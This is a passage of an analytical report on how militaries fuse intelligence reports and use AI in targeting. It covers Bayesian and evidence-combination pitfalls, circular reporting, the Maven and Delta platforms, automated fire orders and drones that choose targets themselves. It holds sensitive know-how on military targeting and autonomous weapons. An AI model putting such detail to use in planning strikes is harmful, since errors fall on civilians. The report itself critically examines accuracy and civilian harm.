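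The remedy is to discount each source before combining them. If software treats both doctors as 90% reliable, it multiplies their figures by 0.9 and leaves 0.1 unassigned. Dempster's rule then gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion and 1% to the tumour, and leaves 5% unassigned, which sensibly summarises their disagreement.

Haenni made a related argument in 2005, blaming Zadeh's model of the situation. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, takes this approach, giving each doctor a separate list of two diagnoses and assuming that the patient has a disease that at least one of them named. In R Project's *Zadeh Example*, the results convert to 49.5% each for meningitis and concussion and 1% for the tumour. *DSmT*, which promotes a competing theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and not the original.

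That is true, but the modification is an improvement, because real doctors and analysts are never infallible. The harder problem is what software should do when its sources conflict strongly. It could refuse to give an answer above a certain level of conflict, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* criticizes such a cutoff because it could accept a conflict of 0.6999 and reject one of 0.7001. Yager's rule instead moves all the conflict into the unassigned part. In a milder version of Zadeh's example, with 90% and 10% in place of 99% and 1%, this rule leaves 99% unassigned, according to *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*. The paper treats this as a weakness because the result contains so little information. For a possible target, though, "don't know" is a useful answer if it prompts somebody to look again.

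### When reports circulate

An analyst who looks for copying between social media accounts can see it, but copying inside a military network can be harder to see. Suppose one headquarters finds a single post about the building and raises its estimate from 20% to 50%. It sends its assessment to a second headquarters without mentioning the post. The second, which has no information of its own, passes the assessment on, and it eventually returns to the first. If staff there treat it as a new report with a likelihood ratio of 4, their estimate rises to 80%. After another round it reaches 94%, without anyone having lied or looked at the building since the original post. Three independent witnesses would justify the same figure.

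Robots have the same difficulty. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) describes drones that share estimates of the positions of objects at sea. Errors in these estimates can be related because the drones started from the same assumptions, observed the same things or relayed each other's information. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the reuse of old maps as another cause and warns that combining such estimates as if they were independent produces overconfident results.

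Combining finished estimates can also count the starting estimate several times. Xu and colleagues work through a case that fits the building. Three analysts start from 20%, each receive a different independent report, and arrive at 10%, 50% and 60%. Multiplying their odds gives a combined estimate of 14%, but the correct answer is 73%. Each analyst's figure already includes the low starting estimate, so the multiplication counts it three times instead of once. Here the mistake makes a strike less likely, but with a starting estimate above 50% it would push the result upwards. Headquarters can avoid this by sending each other the likelihood ratio of each new report instead of their conclusions.

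The best protection against circular reports is provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what has been done to it. Software can recognise a post when it comes back in a later report, as long as every system along the way has kept the original post's identifier.

### Covariance intersection

When nobody knows how far two estimates share their errors, engineers can use a cautious method called covariance intersection. It applies to quantities such as a vehicle's position. Each estimate has a variance, which is the square of its typical error. For independent estimates with variances P₁ and P₂, the usual rule for the combined variance P is

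1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Covariance intersection replaces this with

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. Because the weights add up to 1, the two estimates can't both count in full.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. The usual rule for combining them gives a variance of 0.5, which is right if they are independent. If they are copies with the same error, the second adds nothing and the variance should stay at 1. Covariance intersection, a more cautious rule, gives 1. If two reports each had a typical error of 100 metres, the combined estimate would have a typical error of 71 metres under the usual rule and 100 metres under covariance intersection.

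Covariance intersection can still improve precision when each estimate is more precise in a different respect. Suppose one drone locates a truck with a typical error of 100 metres from north to south and 200 metres from east to west, and another drone does the reverse. Combining their estimates this way gives a typical error of about 126 metres in both directions. If the drones' errors were independent, the usual rule would give 89 metres.

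*Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) explains that such conservative methods guarantee that the stated error is not too small. But covariance intersection treats all the data as fully correlated, so its estimates are pessimistic whenever the sources are at least partly independent (*State Estimation*, 2026). In the example with two 100-metre reports, the area in which the vehicle probably lies is twice as large as it would be under the usual rule. If staff give a weapon a larger area to search, it may encounter more objects that are not the intended target. They could instead use the cautious estimate to decide that they need another observation.

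Knowing more about how the reports are related reduces this drawback. Analysts often have partial knowledge, for instance that two posts share a video but a third does not. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods for completely unknown correlation as mature and methods for partial knowledge as still under research.

A similar rule for the building would take a weighted average of the evidence in the three reports instead of adding it up. The result would be 50%, which is correct for three copies but much too low for three real witnesses. No version of this approach can detect a lie. The guarantee holds only if the uncertainty stated for each original estimate was realistic, so a fake post can still produce a cautious estimate of the position of a truck that doesn't exist.

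### Learned fusion

The methods above need somebody to specify how reliable each source is and how the sources relate to one another. Developers can instead train a neural network to learn this from many past cases with known answers. The network can pick up combinations that nobody would have thought to specify, such as that warm engines matter more when the radios nearby are silent. It can also combine raw images, sound and text, for which writing out likelihood ratios by hand would be infeasible. If the training cases include many reposts, it may learn to give them less weight.

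But a network's confidence is harder to interpret. A score of 0.94 for "military building" can be read as a probability, like the 94% from Bayes' rule, only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 94 out of 100 cases with that score really are military. Developers can check this on test cases and correct the scores, but the network may still be poorly calibrated in a new region, in a new season or against an enemy who has changed tactics. Walter and colleagues, who tested attacks on fused data about ships at sea, consider model confidence a poor guide to whether somebody is deceiving the system.

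Removing a report is also harder with a neural network. If one of three independent reports about the building turns out to be worthless, an analyst who used Bayes' rule can divide out its factor of 4, and the estimate falls from 94% to 80%. A neural network has no such factor. The analyst can run it again without the report, but the new score will be reliable only if the training included cases with missing inputs.

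### What a fused score leaves out

Suppose a map shows 94% next to the building. The number could come from three independent witnesses, from one post that went round the network twice, or from a single excellent source with a likelihood ratio of 64. The score is the same in each case, though a commander might reasonably act on the three witnesses but ask for another look at the building if the only source were the post.

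As with any point on the map, the date of the observations may be missing. The score also covers only the possibilities that the developers included. Software that chooses between "military" and "civilian" can't indicate that the evidence was planted or that it concerns the building next door, so it divides the probability of those explanations between its two answers.

Even a correct and current 94% probability of military use doesn't show who else is in the building. Soldiers may be using the top floor while families live below. If the score is well calibrated and forces strike 100 buildings that have it, they should expect about six to have had no military use. The harm from those six strikes depends heavily on whether the buildings were empty warehouses or schools, which the score doesn't measure.

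Software could show how many original observations the estimate is based on, and how far it would fall if the reports turned out to share an origin. For the building, it would show 50% beside the 94%. The calculation is easy if the system has stored the reports separately, but nobody can recover the reports from the 94% alone.

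## The targeting platforms now in use

Armed forces increasingly combine their reports inside large software platforms, which also help staff choose a weapon and send it an order. The best documented is the American military's Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January.

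Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, classes Maven as a decision support system, so people still decide whether to strike. How well they can catch a bad report depends on what the software shows them and how long they have to look at it.

### How a detection becomes a strike order

The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. It draws on Palantir documents, Pentagon demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to Manson, US Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The data include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents.

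The platform can take in data from 179 sources, but CSIS doesn't list them, so it isn't clear how many are independent of one another.

Computer vision models search the drone and satellite images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts then review the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. In the version Probasco studied, the software also sent each strike request up the chain of command for approval.

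Maven can rank targets as well as weapons. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries in order of strategic importance. After an attack, the software can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. But neither ranking tests whether a target has been correctly identified. An aircraft that is close by and has plenty of fuel is just as good a match when the target is the wrong building.

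The platform solves real problems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, estimated that analysts had spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Much of the material went unseen. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

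### Which open feeds Maven takes in

The evidence is strongest for commercial satellite images. Probasco reports that the army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes lacked easy access to commercial and military satellite images until Maven provided it.

Social media posts also reach Maven, but the documented uses have little to do with targeting. *SETAF-AF public affairs experiment with emerging technology to shape the information environment* (Chase, 2025) describes how the press office of the army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to display the mood on social media during Hurricane Helene in 2024. The public affairs staff who connected Maven to Dataminr's news alerts in 2025 were following that example. NATO's version, however, lets staff look up both targeting data on a potential enemy and social media reports of local unrest without switching databases, according to Breaking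 Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

Ship and aircraft broadcasts probably enter NATO's Maven through Dataminr too. The company's software scans the web in 150 languages and picks up ship and plane transponders. Its chief executive, Ted Bailey, said NATO had deployed the latest version across the alliance inside Maven and that it would go live in September 2026 (Breaking Defense, *Dataminr AI tech to go live on NATO Maven system*, 2026). He also expects the company to begin combining public information with data from the military's own sensors. Bailey said the software alerted users to the first strikes on Iran three minutes before the official start of the operation. If so, it can detect explosions quickly, which is much easier than working out who is inside a building.

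Public posts and transponder signals can therefore reach the same platform as targeting data. None of these accounts documents a case in which such a feed led to a target being listed, and alerts about unrest may never be used to choose targets.

NATO has shown that software can enforce this separation. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the head of AI in NATO's Maven team, gives the example of a commercial image that a member country has supplied on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Staff can attach a tag that keeps the image out of the targeting screens. The tag records what the supplier allows, not whether the image is reliable. The same method could keep an ungraded post off the targeting screens until somebody has checked it. It wouldn't stop an analyst who had seen the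 post elsewhere from typing in the coordinates.

### What language models add

Language models let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. For example, a model might detect that trucks gather at a certain bridge the night before each attack, a pattern that an analyst looking at one image at a time could easily miss.

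Palantir's documents describe tools for querying uploaded files, building specialised assistants, and creating new functions without writing code. Another feature helps staff handle requests to share intelligence with allies. This could shorten a slow process, but it could also speed up circular reporting between headquarters.

The public record doesn't show how much of this influenced particular strikes. Some of the evidence comes from Palantir's demonstrations, including one from 2023 that showed features the company was still planning. The first model in this role was Claude, made by Anthropic, an American company that has since fallen out with the Pentagon over permitted uses. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the estimate but provides no measurement to support it.

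Language models can read text from many sources, which makes them well suited to bringing in open-source reports, but they could also remove the uncertainty in those reports. A report that an unknown account has posted a video of three tracked vehicles might become "tanks reported near the school" in a summary, and a second summary might leave out "reported". No source consulted documents such an error in Maven. An assistant that linked each sentence to the original report would make these errors easier to catch.

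### Why speed and volume do not measure accuracy

According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about one every 86 seconds, and CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

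These totals depend on much more than software. Forces need enough aircraft and missiles to hit 1,000 targets in a day, and staff had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Stanley credited Maven with helping to reach the 13,000, but nobody has published an estimate of how many strikes there would have been without it.

The best-known measure of efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets, so a wrong identification kills nobody. The headcount excludes the engineers who worked on the software, who came from at least 21 companies.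 The comparison is good evidence that the software saves labour, but it includes no error rate.

Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to see that a yellow box surrounds a tank, but hardly enough to find the earliest copy of a video.

Higher volume also means more mistakes at the same error rate. If 5% of targets are wrong, striking 100 targets produces five mistakes, and striking 1,000 produces 50. Even if better software halved the error rate, striking 1,000 would still produce 25. An army could then correctly report that its targeting had become more accurate while it hit five times as many wrong places.

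Few measurements of accuracy are public. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Its success rate was lower outside deserts, which dominated the training data. Soldiers told Probasco that an algorithm had performed worse when the weather changed, although they could work with the developers to improve it. The 2024 figures are too old to describe the current models. They also measure only whether the software recognised an object, so they don't show how often a correctly identified truck was civilian.

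*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, recounts a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha. While American special forces were raiding the nearby compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third. The survivor said all three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his account, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified it.

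Shabibi also examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The investigation's headline makes the stronger claim that harm increased. Timing alone can't show that the software was responsible, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better detection automatically protects civilians.

The White House said all 13,000 targets in Iran were legitimate, but news organisations reported destroyed civilian facilities, among them a primary school in the town of Minab. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour. That may be true, but showing it would require a count of wrong targets, which the published figures don't include.

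### Ukraine's Delta

Ukrainian forces use Delta, a digital map, to share the positions of enemy and friendly troops. Volunteers built the first version, and the defence ministry extended Delta to all levels of the armed forces in August 2025. Delta combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images and distributes targets to drone crews, according to *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of a New York Times report. Its Vezha component gathers live video from drones, and an AI system called Avengers searches that video, mainly for vehicles and military equipment.

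James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who had spent six months with the US assistance group for Ukraine, describes how operators use Avengers in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An operator might watch 30 video feeds chosen from a much larger pool. Avengers scans the connected feeds in the background and raises an alert when it detects a probable vehicle. A person then checks the image and classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as a howitzer, a car or "unknown".

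Once that person publishes the object, every authorised user can see it. The record includes the coordinates, the time, an image, the source, and the name or handle of whoever reported it. A strike crew can message the reporting crew to ask whether the vehicle is still moving. The area's commander, often fairly low-ranking, decides whether to attack. People therefore step in at least twice, to confirm the detection and to order the strike. Crews can also skip the AI and mark targets themselves while watching the video, as David Kirichenko reports for CEPA, another Washington think tank.

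The record keeps much of the detail that a bare outline on a map would leave out. Andreasen contrasts this with American practice, in which soldiers often copy coordinates from one system to another and send screenshots through chat rooms. Andreasen wants the US Army to buy Delta and so may play down its faults, but also warns that an old coordinate or a weak identification can send a drone to the wrong place. Sharing also spreads mistakes more widely. If the person who checks the alert mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, every crew in the area sees the error, though they will also see any correction.

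None of these accounts lists social media posts or eVorog reports among Delta's inputs, but somebody could presumably add a civilian's sighting by hand. Avengers was trained on Ukraine's own set of five million labelled frames from military missions, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*. Mislabelled public photographs are therefore an unlikely source of its errors.

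Most of Delta's performance figures come from Ukrainian officials. Denys Shmyhal, then the defence minister, announced on 8 October 2025 that Avengers detected "unique equipment units" with 70% accuracy and took 2.2 seconds on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. The Ministry of Defence has since said that the system identifies 70% of enemy equipment and analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. Andreasen takes this to mean 70% of the vehicles and equipment visible in the video.

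On that reading, the figure measures the share of enemy vehicles Avengers finds, not how often it raises false alarms. Suppose 1,000 enemy vehicles appear in the video and the system detects 700. If it also flags 70 tractors and civilian vans, about 9% of its alerts are wrong. If it flags 700 tractors and vans, half of its alerts are wrong. The official figure would be 70% in both cases, but in the second, the people checking the alerts would have ten times as many false ones to reject.

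Shmyhal also said that Delta had verified more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets in two months, a quarter of them people. That figure counts hits confirmed afterwards, so it doesn't show how often the original identification was right.

The New York Times reported that Delta had cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from about 20 minutes to between three and five. The ministry puts the manual process at 15 to 20 minutes, but counts only until the guns open fire. Automatic detection takes 2.2 seconds, about 1% of the three-to-five-minute cycle. Most of the remaining time must go on other steps, such as checking the alert, choosing a weapon and getting it to the target. Faster detection would save almost no more time, so any further pressure to speed up is likely to fall on the people who check the alerts.

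A shorter cycle can still prevent some errors, because a moving vehicle has less time to leave the reported position. The benefit depends on how old the information is when the cycle begins. With live drone video, detection and observation happen at almost the same moment. If the lead is a video filmed yesterday and posted today, the vehicle has already had about a day to move before a five-minute response begins.

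### NATO, Britain and other countries

NATO finalised its purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and is authorised to run on NATO's classified network during both real missions and exercises. The system can use language models from several companies, including Mistral and Meta. It has more than 10,000 users, and NATO keeps the data on its own servers.

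Britain is developing a comparable network, ASGARD, which links sensors, targeting software and weapons. The British Army tested a prototype in Estonia in 2025. None of the sources consulted contains an independent measure of its accuracy. Nor do they describe a Russian or Chinese platform in enough detail to compare it with Maven or Delta, though both countries have strong reasons to build one and to disclose little about it.

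### From approval to weapon

Developers are also automating the steps after a person approves a target. Maven sent fire orders to a HIMARS rocket launcher for the first time during a test in 2020, according to Sandboxx. By 2023 it could pass targets to the army's artillery software and generate fire missions in real operations. Lubecke, of NATO's Maven team, wants machines to exchange data directly so that "the human can only get involved when they have to".

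In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a 2026 report for the defence publication Janes, Rozouvan describes a process in which a person approves a target and Palantir's software makes the remaining connections between the sensor and the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet. Palantir's representatives also described a case in which the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

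The account is based on conversations with Palantir, which has an interest in presenting its product as both advanced and under control. Polly Scully, who leads the company's British defence work, told Rozouvan that a human remains involved and that each military can decide, within the law, how much to automate.

In the aircraft example, two people still make a decision. The first approves the target based on the evidence on the screen. The second, the pilot, may be able to see whether the place matches the description, or notice a crowd outside. But unless the pilot can also see the supporting evidence, only the first person can check the intelligence.

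Automation also removes the staff who used to carry information between systems. They caused delays and sometimes mistyped coordinates, so there is a good case for replacing them. But each of them could also notice that the coordinates belonged to a school or that the report was a week old. Software can make some of the same checks, such as comparing every target with a no-strike list, if the list is correct.

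When a strike uses a loitering munition instead of a piloted aircraft, no pilot has to release a missile. The munition still isn't an autonomous weapon if a person picked the specific target. But unless an operator watches the final approach and can abort it, the tap on the tablet is the last human decision before the explosion.

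## What the drone or munition decides for itself

The person who approves a target on a tablet may have looked at a satellite image, two intercepts and a grade for each report. The weapon receives a short instruction containing hardly any of this information, and whatever the instruction omits can't affect the attack.

### What the instruction contains

The simplest instruction is a set of coordinates. A munition given only coordinates flies to them and explodes, whether they belong to a barracks or a clinic. If the instruction also includes a type of target, such as a truck, the munition can correct for a position that is 50 metres off or a truck that has since moved across the yard. Staff can also specify an area and a type of target but no particular object. The munition then selects the object itself, as the Harpy does with radars. A time limit ends the search before the information behind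 it becomes too old.

The larger the area a munition searches, the more civilian vehicles it is likely to encounter. Suppose a district has one civilian truck for every five square kilometres. A circle with a radius of 1 kilometre will contain 0.6 civilian trucks on average, and one with a radius of 5 kilometres will contain about 16. If the larger circle also contains one military truck, a munition that attacks the first truck it finds will most likely hit a civilian one.

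Bode and Watts argue that as munitions that select targets by sensor become able to fly farther and for longer, it becomes harder to foresee where, when and against whom they will use force. Both want states to limit how long such weapons may operate and over how large an area.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the first half of 2025, describes Griselda, software that extracts sightings of Russian equipment from soldiers' group chats and intercepted calls. The sightings appear on the Delta map, and nearby drone operators can fly there to check them. CSIS also lists reports that civilians send through chatbots among the texts the Ukrainian military receives, though it doesn't say that Griselda processes them. In this arrangement, a person watches live video of the place before anyone attacks it. A munition without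 a video link could go to the same point, but its own recognition software would be the only check on arrival.

### From launch to impact

The munition first has to find its way. *Smart weapons* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that some drones compare the ground below them with stored maps, because jamming can block satellite navigation. If the drone gets its location wrong, it may search the wrong village, even if its description of the target is accurate.

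CSIS divides automatic target recognition into three steps. The software detects something of interest in the image, classifies it as the thing it most resembles, and tracks its position from frame to frame. It can only choose from categories the developers included, so a recogniser trained on trucks and tanks but not on mobile libraries may well label a mobile library as a truck.

A drone can follow an object without recognising it. Once an operator marks an object on the screen, the tracking software only has to find the same pattern in each new frame, whether the object is a howitzer or a haystack. The drone can then finish its approach even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. If recognition software chooses the target instead, and no person has to approve the choice, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, but its dive would look the same to a witness on the ground.

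Jamming explains much of the demand for this software. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A strike counts as a success here if the drone reaches the object the operator aimed at, or lands within a reasonable distance of it, even if that object is a civilian van.

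### What a correct recognition can confirm

Suppose upstream reports give an 80% chance that the truck behind a certain farm carries ammunition for an army. A munition arrives, and its software labels the object behind the farm a truck with 99% confidence. That score only concerns whether the object is a truck, so the chance that the truck is military is still about 80%. A farmer's truck of the same model would have produced the same label and score, so the recognition has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question of who uses the truck.

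The camera can therefore catch some upstream errors but not others:

| Upstream error | What the camera shows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The army truck has left | An empty yard | The munition finds no match and can break off |
| The army truck has left and a farmer's truck has arrived | A truck | The munition hits the farmer's truck |
| The truck belonged to the farmer all along | A truck | The munition hits the farmer's truck |
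| The coordinates are for the farm next door | Whatever is parked there | The munition attacks only if it finds a truck |

In the second and third cases, the recognition software makes no mistake. Engineers who reviewed the flight afterwards could correctly report that the munition found and hit a truck at the right coordinates.

Better recognition by the munition helps only up to a limit set by how well staff choose targets. Suppose 80% of the trucks that staff choose are military, and munitions hit the chosen truck 90% of the time. Then 72% of attacks hit a military truck, ignoring cases where a munition misses the chosen truck and hits another military one. Raising the munitions' accuracy to 99% increases this to about 79%, and even perfect munitions could not exceed 80%. Raising the staff's accuracy to 90% instead would give 81% with the original munitions.

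The limit matters less for some targets. Few civilians own a howitzer, so correctly recognising one is strong evidence that it is military. This is why the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Trucks, vans and most buildings are much harder to judge. CSIS describes software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System that recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things. The label "civilian car" in such a list describes the vehicle's shape, and soldiers also drive civilian cars.

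Open-source material can also affect how a drone recognizes targets, because developers can use it to train the recognition software. CSIS reports that ZIR System trained its software for strike drones on open-source data, and that Ukrainian companies can collect training images from social media as well as from their own battlefield operations. CSIS doesn't say which public images ZIR used.

Developers can test the software on a separate set of images to catch some of the errors that mislabelled images cause. The team behind Ukraine's Avengers keeps such a set, which includes tanks under nets and in bushes. But the test can only compare the software's labels with the labels people gave the images. If a photograph doesn't show who uses a truck, people can label the user only if they know from another source, and even then the software can't learn to recognise the user from the photograph.

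### The Lancet and the doubts of 2025

In their 2023 catalogue, Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two loitering munitions, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. The Lancet-3 reportedly had trouble with its automatic lock-on in late 2023 and early 2024, according to Stepanenko's 2025 report for the Institute for the Study of War, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

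The upstream information was apparently fine in that case, since the vehicle was there and the Lancet had found it, but the tracking failed. Other clips showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them attacking camouflaged targets. Armies have little reason to publish their misses, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the footage.

A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw" in May 2025. According to Stepanenko, the manufacturer said that small front-line drones had problems following moving targets and that their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS gives much longer distances for about the same period, with an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The two may be describing different aircraft, because the manufacturer also said that guidance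 normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. But CSIS relied heavily on interviews with officials and companies, who had reasons to be optimistic. The manufacturer was speaking against its own interest, which makes the lower figure more believable for small drones.

Both armies turned instead to fibre-optic drones, which don't need recognition software to withstand jamming. They trail a thin cable that carries video and commands, so jammers can't cut the link and an operator can steer until impact.

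Stepanenko concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. Purchasing figures supported this. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the about 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. But there were already signs of change. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert had reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that selected targets without an operator's approval, in test groups of two to six.

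### The Hornet and the position in 2026

Stepanenko's conclusion is now out of date. Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone on the front line to have these features, so evidently many still lack them.

The clearest evidence of scale concerns the Hornet, a loitering munition from the American company Perennial Autonomy. A defence source said in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, a report for Janes. That averages about 110 a day. The source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

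It is less clear who chose the targets. Janes says the Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. Both statements could be true if operators approve each target over a video link, or if staff choose a particular object before launch and leave only the approach to the software. The ministry's general statement also may not hold for every flight, and Rozouvan's source doesn't show which explanation is correct.

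What the drone decides for itself matters at long range because its target can move during the flight. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A 200-kilometre flight at 150 kilometres an hour would take 80 minutes, and in that time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could get 53 kilometres from its reported position. A fuel depot would still be there, but to attack the truck, somebody would have to find it again on video, or the software would have to search for one that looked like it.

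The Russian state news agency Tass also quoted a security source who said most Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes, while operators still control some of those sent against high-value targets. This doesn't show that software chose any targets, because a drone can follow a pre-programmed route to a building that a person selected.

Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target in drone attacks, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a New York Times report. They examined the wreckage from several attacks, including one on 6 July 2026 in which a Russian drone approached a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. According to Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, they found no antenna in the wreckage, and the drone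 had been seeking propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise.

The missing antenna is weaker evidence than the software, since an explosion can destroy or scatter parts. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable. The code can show what the drone was able to look for, but not whether a person had also marked the tanks before launch. The investigators work for one side in the war, but other experts could check their interpretation if Ukraine released the code.

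If the investigators are right, people chose the petrol station and software chose the tanks. The software may have recognized the tanks correctly, because petrol stations do have propane tanks. But the shape of a tank doesn't show whether the gas is for an army or for people's kitchens. The drone then missed, a separate failure in the final approach that killed the people sheltering nearby.

### What people delegated in the Swedish test

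A test in Sweden shows how people and software can divide the work. In January 2026 BAE Systems' ALMA, a small drone with onboard AI from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, flew over a snow-covered test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with explosives. The drone relied on a map that people had drawn, according to Amir (2026), who reported the test for TechRadar in September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

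According to InternetUA's summary of that report, people defined the mission, set its parameters and started it. A pilot stood by with an unbroken connection to the drone but never had to intervene. The software handled everything between the launch and the hit, including choosing among the objects it found.

People had decided in advance, by drawing the map, that the drone could attack suitable objects inside the area. That decision is easy on a test range, where the organisers know what every vehicle is. In a real district, it would depend on earlier information, such as a report that the villagers had left. If they had since come back, the drone could search the right area and rank the objects in it exactly as its developers intended, and still include a family's van among the possible targets.

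To rank an engineering vehicle above a truck, the drone also needs a scale of value, which people supplied either directly or through the training examples. The published accounts don't describe that scale, give the number of attempts the drone made, or mention whether any civilian vehicles were present. BAE's own press release about the event left out the hit. The test is good evidence that a small drone can complete the whole sequence, but one success is little evidence of how often it would choose correctly.

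Scaleout also says it can use new sensor data to adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day, according to 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news outlet relaying an Ars Technica report. This would help when an enemy changes its camouflage or the first snow falls. It would also leave very little time to check the new training data before the next flight.

### Whether larger models could check more

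The recognisers in these drones are small models that do one narrow job. A large general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, could in principle analyse the whole scene, including a queue at a petrol pump or washing on a line beside the truck. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines whether drones could use such models.

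The largest AI models need more memory and electrical power than a small drone can carry. An army could run the model on computers elsewhere and send it the drone's video, but then the drone depends on a link that the enemy can jam. A smaller model on the drone doesn't need the link but can handle fewer situations. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two approaches, with the most sophisticated autonomy appearing first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive drones.

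Speed is another obstacle to using large models on drones. Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres a second first recognises its target from 1 kilometre away, about 33 seconds before reaching it. A small model that processes 30 frames a second can examine about 1,000 frames in that time. A large model that took five seconds per frame could examine only six, and the drone would travel 150 metres during each one. GovAI finds that large models are too slow for many fast drone tasks and have not yet been shown to work reliably in changing conditions.

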